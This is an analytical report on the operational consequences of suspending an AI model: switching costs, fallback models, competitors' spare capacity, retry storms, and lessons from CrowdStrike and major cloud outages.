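While a model is offline, its users need another model that can do the same work, and the company running that model needs enough chips to serve them. A hospital that has carefully tested a backup can't use it if the backup's servers are full, and a firm whose software works with only one model can't switch even if servers for other models are idle.

### What a customer needs before switching

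A home user can switch to a competitor's chatbot within minutes, but a business needs a contract with another provider and usage limits high enough for all its traffic. Its privacy and security staff must approve sending customers' data to that provider in every country where the firm operates. Developers must then adapt the prompts (the standing instructions their software sends to the model), connect the new model to the firm's tools and test the results.

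*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually full account of one such move. In it, Verint, which makes customer-service software, describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku, a small model nearing retirement, in a service that answers questions for call-centre staff. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Verint makes a replacement like this roughly every 12 months.

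Verint excluded many models before testing because they failed its review of bias, data location and licensing, or cost too much to host outside the United States. It tested the remaining eleven. It ruled out both of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models because they couldn't reliably produce answers in the format its software reads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the old model but too slow, with a median response time of 1.9 seconds against 1.1 on Verint's own questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored best, but was available to Verint in only one of the four non-US regions it compared. Verint chose two replacements, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most requests and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for those involving files.

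Using another AI model to grade the candidates may save time, but it can overstate their accuracy. Verint's best automatic grader accepted about 91% of correct answers on the company's own questions, but also 38% of wrong ones. If a fraction p of a model's answers is correct, that grader passes 0.905p + 0.375(1 − p) of all its answers, so a model with a 70% pass rate is right only about 61% of the time. Three people graded a sample of answers by hand so that the team could correct for this.

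Nobody could do all this on the evening of a suspension, but a firm that has done it beforehand and kept the results up to date may only need to change a setting.

### How much quality changes

On Verint's own questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 13 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku, the model being replaced, while the weakest candidate, Amazon's Nova Micro, scored about 9 points lower. Most candidates did better than Claude 3 Haiku because it was an old, small model and they were newer. Customers of a suspended frontier model would usually be moving to a weaker one, so they shouldn't expect similar gains.

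Prompts caused less trouble than Verint expected. Its engineers rewrote them for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result on a test of logical inference. Giving one model a prompt tuned for another lowered its accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of its answers the same.

An agent depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, and developers often tune the harness to one model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) studies agents that work on software security. In that paper, a harness built for one model lowered another model's success rate by 12.2 points compared with that model's ordinary harness. The same harness raised a weaker model's success rate by 24.5 points, but a harness built for the weaker model raised it by 32.2 points.

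Other experiments had mixed results on how well harnesses transfer between models. Across ten harnesses in *VERSE* (2026), the average benefit almost disappeared when the model changed. But a harness in *MemoHarness* (2026) improved all six of the other models tested, and one in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) helped in all five alternative set-ups. A plausible explanation, given in *VERSE*, is that the parts of a harness that carry over are those that fix mistakes common to many models rather than one model's quirks. These experiments compare each model with its own baseline, so they don't measure how much worse a customer's agent would perform on a fallback model than on the suspended one.

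Switching models mid-conversation has its own effects. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early replies in a conversation and another write the last one. They compared the result with a conversation that the second model wrote alone, for all 72 ordered pairs of nine models.

Switching models made a statistically significant difference for 16 pairs on a reading test and 18 on a test of following instructions that build up over the conversation. At the 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce about four. On the instructions test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano, while GPT-5 nano did 13 points better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switches within the GPT-5 family had little effect on the reading test but larger effects, in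 both directions, on the instructions test. Customers can't assume that an older model from the same company will continue a conversation smoothly.

When a replacement model takes over a longer job, it inherits more of its predecessor's records. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found signs that a replacement adopts some of its predecessor's ways of working from these records, which is another reason to check a suspect model's notes before passing them on.

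### How many firms have a working backup?

Many companies already use several models. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 69% of the companies monitored by Datadog run three or more. In a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 81% expected to rely on at least two providers in 2026. Enthusiasm was lower in the survey in Box's *Change*, where 44% called using several models the best way to expand their use of AI and 23% were standardising on one. Dataiku and Box both sell AI software to businesses.

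These figures count the models or suppliers a firm uses, and a firm can use several without having a backup. It might use GPT for customer service and Claude for programming, with neither set up to take over from the other. A firm with three models might also get them all from one company, which would help if only the newest model were suspended but not if all of the company's models were. The share of firms with a second provider ready to take over is probably well below 81%.

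Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, suggests that firms test a fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a task. Staff should be able to finish with the fallback without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers.

### Could competitors absorb the traffic?

Suppose that all AI companies together handle 100 units of work, and that one company handling 30 of them withdraws all its models. The other companies handle the remaining 70 units, which takes up 80% of their capacity. Their total capacity is 70 ÷ 0.8 = 87.5 units, so they have 17.5 to spare. If all 30 displaced units move to them, they cannot handle 12.5, or about 42% of the displaced work.

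These figures are illustrative, but the calculation gives a general rule. If the withdrawn company handled a share s of the work, its competitors can absorb all of that share only if they were using no more than 1 − s of their capacity. For a company with 30% of the work, competitors would have to leave at least 30% of their expensive chips idle in ordinary times, which few would do voluntarily.

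Published market shares can replace the made-up 30%. Anthropic had 20.7% of the traffic on OpenRouter in the week of the June suspension. OpenAI receives about 56% of business spending on models, according to a survey by the investment firm a16z. Neither figure is a share of computing power, and the utilisation rates below are assumptions.

| Share of work withdrawn | Unserved if competitors are 70% full | 80% full | 90% full |
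|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7% (Anthropic on OpenRouter) | 0% | 4% | 57% |
| 30% (illustrative) | 0% | 42% | 74% |
| 56% (OpenAI's share of spending) | 66% | 80% | 91% |

Suspending several providers at once would leave far less spare capacity. If companies carrying 85 of the 100 units stopped together and the rest were already 80% full, about 96% of the displaced work could not be moved to another provider.

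Many people would wait, which would ease the shortage, and companies could ease it further by limiting free accounts or temporarily moving chips from training to serving customers. But demand has daily peaks, and if the suspension began during one, there would be less spare capacity than the daily average suggests.

#### Retries and queues

Software usually resends a failed request, which makes an overload worse. In the first example, competitors have room for 87.5 units but receive 100. Suppose programs retry each rejected request up to twice, and half of all attempts fail. The original 100 units then lead to 50 units of first retries and 25 of second retries, for a total of 175, twice the capacity. The competitors still complete only 87.5 units, or fewer if rejecting requests also uses computing power.

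OpenAI has seen this on a smaller scale. On 20 April 2026, a brief fault revealed that the system that authorises ChatGPT requests had too little spare capacity, and retries turned the fault into a disruption of about 100 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). On another occasion, a cloud provider took one of several database copies offline for maintenance, and its traffic moved to the others. OpenAI found that unexpected retries then added to the load, and requests began to fail.

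Users would notice delays before outright failures. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average wait is the average job time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. The wait is shorter when several servers share a queue, but it rises steeply in the same way. For jobs that take ten seconds on average, the model gives these waits:

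| Capacity in use | One server | Ten servers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 190 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 99% | 990 seconds | 96 seconds |

At 100% of capacity and above, the queue keeps growing until people give up or the servers turn requests away. Real AI servers process many requests together and form much larger pools, so they can run closer to full before waits become noticeable, which gives operators less warning when demand passes the limit.

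### Why the newest model is easier to replace

A company that withdraws only its newest model still has the chips that ran it. Suppose the newest model handled 20 of the company's 30 units of demand and an older model handled the other 10. Once engineers load the older model onto the freed servers, the company can serve all 30 units without needing competitors' spare capacity, provided the older model needs no more computing per request than the newest one.

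The difficult period is before those servers are ready. If the older model's servers were 80% full, they have room for only 2.5 of the 20 units that arrive. In July 2026, a routing change at OpenAI sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI reported that people couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, although the company had enough servers overall.

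Another OpenAI incident gives some idea of how fast a company can move chips between services. On 30 July, ChatGPT ran short of capacity at about 6:20 am Pacific Time. More than an hour later, at 7:26, engineers began adding capacity, and at 7:37 they began moving it to the worst-affected area. Service was back to normal by 7:47, about 20 minutes after they started adding capacity, according to OpenAI (2026).

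The shortage on 10 February went less smoothly. Paying users had trouble for 105 minutes because one group of GPT-5.2 servers had less capacity than OpenAI thought. Engineers turned away some requests, disabled some retries and borrowed capacity from other plans. However, OpenAI (2026) reports that some of the borrowed capacity was incompatible and caused further errors. In both cases, engineers were adding capacity to a service that was already running. Converting every server that held the newest model would be a bigger job and would probably take longer.

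A company can prepare by keeping the older model on more servers than it normally needs. It can also refuse requests for the suspended model immediately but admit that model's users to the older one in stages. Anthropic may have got some of the benefit of staging by accident in June, because its API didn't redirect requests, so customers would have moved to Opus 4.8 at different times.

In a whole-provider suspension, the company's chips would sit idle unless a competitor could use them. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to a stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX owns the maker of the Grok chatbot and could in principle run Grok on those machines, but Anthropic would have to agree to give them up. Cancelling the contract takes 90 days.

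### What AI outages show

An outage is like an unannounced suspension of a whole provider, except that the company is trying to end it as quickly as possible. OpenAI had one on 11 December 2024, when new monitoring software overwhelmed the systems that manage its servers and took down ChatGPT and the API for more than four hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of its AI servers from the network, and errors continued for much of the day.

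Outages became much more common as use grew. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, which collects complaints about online services. Ookla counted the days on which US complaints about one of four big AI apps exceeded ten times that app's usual level. There were 6 in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic figures that put the Claude API's availability at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption.

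The best evidence that people leaving one chatbot can overload another comes from early March 2026. Some users were cancelling ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement to supply US defence networks, and Claude rose to the top of the app store rankings. Claude then failed for several hours one morning. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests the influx of users may help explain the failure. These users left over several days, while ChatGPT was still running. A suspension of ChatGPT would send many more people looking for an alternative, most of them within hours.

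Claude's later outages provide less evidence about displaced users. On 26 and 27 March, a slow network inside Claude's cloud infrastructure caused errors on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until engineers moved the work elsewhere, an Anthropic engineer explained on Hacker News (2026). On 23 June, users around the world got errors and blank responses, according to the OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026). An outage on 27 July drew more than 2,000 complaints but ended within an hour, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) reports. Failures at other companies can also take a model offline. OpenAI (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the OpenAI API had errors for nearly seven hours on 23 July after the company lost part of its connection to an infrastructure provider.

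#### Three chatbots at once

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed. The start and end times come from the companies' status pages, as reported by Ticong, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

| Service | Start (Eastern Time) | End | Company's explanation |
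|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 am | 12:16 pm | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 am | 1:07 pm | An outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 am | 12:55 pm | "A routing error" |

All three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. A firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup could have lost both.

Nobody has publicly identified a common cause. One possible link is that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI, which apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Neither company has confirmed that Claude was affected by that outage, and Claude's errors began a few minutes before Grok's, though status pages give only rough times. If the two did share a fault, a customer who had bought Grok as a backup for Claude would have had little way of knowing about it.

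OpenAI's explanation suggests that its own mistake caused ChatGPT's trouble, although the timing, 80 minutes after Claude's trouble started, would also fit a wave of displaced users. Complaints about Google's Gemini rose that morning too. Google never reported an outage, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026), and CircleID found no record of one in Google's cloud status history. Gemini may have slowed under extra demand, or people may have blamed it for problems elsewhere. There is therefore no firm evidence from that morning that one chatbot's failure overloaded another, and the disruption was too short to show how customers would cope with several days without all three.

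### The government's attempt to stop using Claude

The US government had much more time to switch. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in March also barred defence contractors from using Claude on government work, as Kahn explains. The military had six months to finish switching.

The Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows by mid-June. At that pace it could have finished on time, although the last third may well have included the hardest cases. Progress was also uneven. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had released that model only two weeks earlier, so those parts of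 the agency must have started using a new Claude model more than three months after the order to stop using Claude.

The wider ban did not last. On 28 August, a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later, the Pentagon's Emil Michael insisted that the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). But by 9 September, Anthropic was offering agencies its newer Fable 5.1. In late October, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed a 40% discount for agencies that use Claude, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

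The dispute makes the phase-out an imperfect measure of how long a switch takes. Officials who expected a court or a new deal to reverse the order had good reason to go slowly, while the Pentagon, which wanted to leave, may have moved faster than an ordinary company would. Still, even with its determination and large budget, the Pentagon needed about three months to move two-thirds of its work. Claude kept running on the military's systems during that time, so staff could test a replacement before giving it up. After a sudden suspension, they would have had to do the same work without it.

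## What the CrowdStrike failure and cloud outages show

When a shared computer service fails without warning, its customers have no time to test a replacement. Several large failures since 2024 show how customers cope, and the companies responsible have published detailed accounts, often with minute-by-minute timelines. These companies were trying to restore service as fast as they could, unlike a company that suspends a model on purpose.

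The best-known failure began on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft count cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

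### A field that nobody had tested

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these files contain settings, not program code, and let the company respond quickly to new kinds of attack. In July 2024 CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout of these files, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

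The mistake was small. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern to catch attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because the tests and the first four patterns all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed a 21st value.

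One of the two patterns that CrowdStrike released on 19 July needed a 21st value, which the sensor did not supply. The company's automatic checker let the pattern through because it assumed that the sensor would supply all 21. When the sensor looked for the missing value, it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole computer.

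### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Macs, Linux machines and any Windows computers that were offline between those times were unaffected. The others already had the file on their disks when it was withdrawn. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that runs before other programs. An affected computer could therefore load the bad file and crash at each restart before it could download the correction.

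Technicians often had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, so the speed of recovery depended on the number of technicians. If 10,000 computers crash and each needs 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs take 2,500 hours of work, or 50 hours for a team of 50 working without a break.

By 5 pm Pacific Time on 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update. That count includes computers that never crashed, so if half of the sensors had gone down, a 1% shortfall would mean that 2% of the crashed machines were still offline. The count also varies by about 1% in an ordinary week, so it can't show exactly when the last repairs finished.

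### How hospitals coped

The best measurements of the effect on users come from a University of California San Diego study of US hospitals, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. The researchers used automatic scans that regularly contact hospitals' internet-facing systems, including the standard connections for sharing patient records, and record which ones respond. At least 759 hospitals had some disruption, and more than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients use or that directly support their care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

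*UCSD Study* (Gamble, 2025) reports that the 759 hospitals were 34% of those in the study, so the study must have covered about 2,200. The median outage lasted about five hours, but some lasted more than 48. Hospitals presumably repaired the servers behind these services first and ordinary desktop computers later.

A hospital's online services could respond to every scan while hundreds of crashed computers sat on its wards, so the study would understate the disruption. But an outside scan can't show why a service has stopped responding, so some of the outages may have had other causes. It also can't show whether any patients were harmed.

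During the CrowdStrike outage, staff at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, had to use paper to keep care going. Once the outage ended, they had the extra work of rushing to update the electronic records, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Executives there told the publication that the outage had taught them lessons about preparing for downtime, which hospitals can also practice through planned drills.

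### Changes that reach every region at once

Google Cloud failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025. Google had added code to Service Control, a system that checks customers' requests against quotas and other policies. It rolled out the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when the system processed a certain kind of policy, so it never ran during the rollout. At about 10:45 am Pacific Time, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region, according to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025).

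BTW Media reported that more than 50 Google services had problems, including Vertex AI, which companies use to run AI models. The outage lasted almost seven and a half hours, though most regions recovered within two hours.

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, made the same kind of mistake on 18 November 2025. Its network uses a file of traits to recognise automated visitors, and it sends a new copy to every machine every few minutes because attackers keep changing tactics. A change to database permissions doubled the file's size by filling it with duplicates. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that handles web traffic. The software failed, and visitors to sites that use Cloudflare got error pages. Cloudflare (2025) called it its worst outage since 2019.

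All three companies had good reasons to send these files everywhere quickly. An AI company suspending a model has similar reasons, because a rollout over several days would leave the danger in place. But it can test the suspension command on a few servers beforehand and keep the command simple, so that it only refuses requests for one named model.

The command also needs protection against careless use. In February 2026, a Cloudflare job meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, before engineers stopped it, and that the disruption lasted six hours. If somebody runs a suspension command without entering a model's name, the command should fail rather than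 withdraw every model the company has.

Google's response in June 2025 shows how fast a global switch can work. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had an emergency control, called the red button, ready after about 25 minutes. It took effect worldwide within 40 minutes of the start, according to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer. Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to close its API in June 2026, but it had to interpret an order and coordinate partners, whereas Google was disabling one function inside its own systems.

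### Dependencies that appear only when they fail

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database service. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. Several copies of an automatic program keep those addresses up to date. One copy was running late and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB in Northern Virginia with no address, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

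The outage also affected many customers who had never chosen DynamoDB. AWS couldn't start new virtual servers in the region, because the system that manages its physical machines depends on the database. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every AWS region couldn't run queries on Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, because a defect made it look up users' groups in Northern Virginia. A company that kept all its data in Europe would have had little reason to expect this.

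Failures also pass from one supplier to the next. According to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), the software company lost several services, including the machines that test and build its customers' code, for 2 hours and 56 minutes during the Google outage. A firm that relied on GitLab but didn't use Google Cloud itself could still have been unable to release its software that afternoon.

The largest outage of 2026 was probably Microsoft's. On 12 November, Exchange Online, which stores email and calendars for organisations, stopped working for many customers in 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, cited in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, had no email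 for nearly 18 of those hours.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* that some features of Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot also failed, because they draw on users' mailboxes. Even if the AI models behind Copilot had been running perfectly, they could not have summarized a user's morning email. Courts postponed cases, Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned of slower prescriptions, and an electric vehicle maker put off its earnings call.

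Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. If either had needed to suspend a model that day, it might have had trouble reaching its staff and customers by email.

A developer that suspends a model faces the same uncertainty about who depends on it. AWS knows its own systems better than almost any outsider could, yet it still had a defect that linked every region to a single region. A list of dependants compiled from contracts and diagrams will therefore have gaps until someone tests it by disconnecting the service.

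### When the repair tools fail too

During the AWS outage, customers couldn't open or read support cases for almost three hours. The support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account information returned invalid data, which caused the site to block legitimate users. The designers had planned only for that system failing to respond. AWS's engineers also had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

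Google's public status page relied on the systems that failed in June 2025, which delayed the company's first notice by about an hour, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots. This may have prevented some of them from routing their traffic around Cloudflare until it recovered.

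Cloudflare hosts its status page with another company for this reason, but that page happened to go down at the same time. At first, only some of the database's machines were producing the bad file, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, and took about three hours from the first errors to replace the file.

The Microsoft outage affected security tools, including Defender, which looks for attacks, and Intune, which administrators use to manage employees' devices. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) raises the concern that organisations might have missed critical security alerts.

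Most of these tools should keep working during a model suspension. Anthropic's status page worked on the night of 12 June 2026, and customers could still log in. The exceptions are tools that call the suspended model, such as an assistant that answers customers' support questions.

### Backups that fail under the load

There is no firm evidence that one chatbot's failure has overloaded another, but in two cloud outages in the autumn of 2026, displaced work overloaded the systems that received it. On 20 October, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London. The site normally has two supplies, but Google had disconnected the other for repairs after a generator test the week before. The generators did not start because their controller detected voltage on the disconnected supply and registered the site as still having power.

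The batteries ran out after only a few minutes, and programs automatically moved their work to Google's two neighbouring zones, or groups of data centres. The sudden load filled the available capacity there, and customers whose own servers had never lost power began to see delays and errors. Some customers' backups in another zone couldn't start for lack of room. Automatic switching for AlloyDB, a database service, began up to 95 minutes late. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026), and Haranas reports that it affected Royal Mail, HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Revolut.

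Microsoft's outage in November spread in the same way. The gateway servers that pass traffic to Exchange Online had contained a hidden defect since a July update. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced capacity when traffic from Teams moved onto the gateways during the daily peak in North American use. Microsoft (2026) describes this combination as within normal limits, but under the extra load the defect made servers stop responding. The system then redistributed traffic as capacity fell.

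Capacity fell by 14%, and more than 80% of the affected gateways eventually stopped responding, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Losing 14% of the servers means each of the others must handle about 16% more work, since 1 ÷ 0.86 is roughly 1.16. If 80% fail while demand stays the same, each remaining server receives five times its normal share. A system that automatically redirects all traffic can keep doing so even when it would be better to turn some users away.

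The failures in London and at Microsoft suggest that an AI company moving users to an older model should set a hard limit on how much redirected traffic that model accepts, and show a clear error message to everyone over the limit. The company would turn some users away to keep the service running for the rest.

### Why restarting takes longer than fixing

In each of the failures below, engineers removed the original cause long before customers had a normal service again.

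| Failure | Time to remove the cause | Time until service was back |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days for about 99% of sensors |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 40 minutes | 7 hours 27 minutes |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6 hours 8 minutes |

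AWS gives the clearest account of the delay. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing, and can't put new work on a server without one. Many leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the database came back at 2:25 am Pacific Time, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse".

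Such a system can't recover by itself. Suppose it completes 100 jobs a second and each job expires after 60 seconds. Once more than 6,000 jobs are waiting, a new one will expire before its turn comes. If the system still works through expired jobs in order, and each of them rejoins the queue, it will be fully busy and achieve nothing until someone empties the queue or holds back new arrivals.

AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before finding one that worked. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 the system had renewed every lease. New servers could then start, but they often couldn't connect to anything because a backlog of network settings had also built up. That backlog didn't clear until 10:36, and engineers lifted the last limits at 1:50 pm. Servers that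 were already running when the outage began worked throughout.

Google had a similar problem in June 2025, when the copies of Service Control in its larger regions all restarted together and overloaded the database they depend on. Programs usually prevent this by waiting a random time before trying again, and longer after each failure, which spreads out the requests. Google's programs lacked that delay, according to BTW Media. At Cloudflare, after web traffic had largely recovered, a rush of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes.

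Google handled the London restart more cautiously. Power had returned to the data halls by 8:20 am local time, but the sudden loss had left many storage devices needing repair. Engineers held back services that would have made the problem worse, and began gradually letting traffic in at 11:45.

Bringing back a suspended AI model should be easier to manage. The company can choose a quiet hour and have extra servers ready, and most of the programs that failed on the first night will have stopped retrying weeks earlier. The dangerous surge in traffic comes at the start of a suspension, when users all switch to the fallback model at once.

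### What the failures cost

According to rough estimates in the health-technology publication DHInsights, the CrowdStrike failure cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, between $5 billion and $10 billion, and the health-care industry close to $2 billion. The Fortune 500 figure leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and most foreign firms, so the worldwide total was presumably higher.

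Even if all 8.5 million devices had belonged to Fortune 500 companies, the estimated loss would come to about $590 to $1,180 per device. Deleting a file takes a technician minutes, so most of the loss must have come from work that stopped while computers were down. Airlines, for example, can't later sell the seats on cancelled flights. Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike over its losses.

For the AWS outage, CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* mentions a potential loss of $581 million, about a ninth of the low estimate for CrowdStrike. The figure is probably lower because AWS customers' existing servers and office computers kept working, so many people could carry on with other work. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, was down for more than eight hours the following week. The outage affected an airline, an airport and a telecoms company, but CRN judged it less disruptive.

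Figures for the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 are even vaguer. Bob Venero, who runs a company that resells Microsoft's products, spoke of "millions and millions of dollars lost". Haranas also cites two surveys. In the Uptime Institute's, 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, and in the one by the software company New Relic, the average cost of a high-impact outage was $1.85 million an hour.

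Multiplying New Relic's average by the length of an outage and the number of customers would give a misleading total. The average covers outages that businesses classed as serious, but many customers of a large cloud barely notice when one service fails. Losses also don't rise evenly with time. Staff can spend the first hours on other tasks and catch up later, but a missed payroll or a cancelled operation may cause greater losses than all the hours before it. Estimates of the cost of a model suspension that use these figures should allow for both effects.

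### How losing a model differs

| | CrowdStrike failure | Cloud outage | Model suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' own computers | Crashed and needed repair | Kept working | Keep working |
| Warning | None | Usually none | Possible, unless the danger is urgent |
| Substitute | None until the repair | Another region or provider, if the customer has prepared one | Often an older or rival model |
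| Length | Hours to days | Usually hours | Possibly weeks or longer |
| What ends it | Someone repairs each machine | Engineers fix a fault | People decide that the model is safe enough |

In its first hours, a suspension would be less disruptive than the CrowdStrike failure was. A nurse whose AI assistant stops working still has a computer, a records system and a phone. The company that withdraws the model also knows what it has switched off and why, so it wouldn't lose time to a wrong diagnosis the way Cloudflare did. Deutscher reports that Microsoft first attributed its November outage to an earlier network upgrade and then, in a report three days later, to the Windows defect.

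The nearest equivalent to CrowdStrike's stranded computers is a model that runs where its developer can't reach it, such as Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. The developer can correct its own servers in an evening, but someone else has to act at every site it can't reach.

Advance warning also limits disruption. With an hour's notice, a firm can finish jobs under way, tell its staff and switch to a fallback. With even a few minutes' notice, the hospitals in 2024 could have kept some computers switched off. But when the danger is misuse, a public warning also alerts attackers.

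A suspension compares less favourably with a cloud outage the longer it lasts. Most cloud customers can wait out an outage because they know the operator is losing money every minute and will probably fix it by the next day. The closest cloud parallel to a long suspension began in March 2026, when drones knocked out several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. More attacks disrupted AWS in the region weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres. But those centres ran the same software, so customers didn't need to check whether it would give different answers, as they would with a replacement AI model.

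A firm that doesn't know when a model will return has to decide whether to wait or switch to a rival. Suppose it loses €10,000 for each day without the model, and switching would cost €50,000. It should wait if the model will be back in three days and switch at once if the model will be gone for a month. If it doesn't know how long the absence will last, it can wait five days, until its losses equal the cost of switching, and then switch. It will never lose more than €100,000, twice what it would have lost if it had known the length in advance. Mathematicians call this the ski-rental problem, after the choice between renting skis and buying them.

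The rule assumes that the firm can switch instantly, but the firm has to test the replacement first. It would do better to start testing on the first day and delay only the decision to switch. An outage of a few hours never reaches the threshold for switching, so a firm can handle outages well and still have no plan for a suspension.

### Which precautions to copy

CrowdStrike now sends each new pattern file to a small group of computers, then to larger and larger groups, checking for problems at each stage. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files. AI companies' safety filters and routing changes are settings files much like CrowdStrike's, and a faulty filter that refused every request would look to users like a suspension. AI companies could release these files in stages too.

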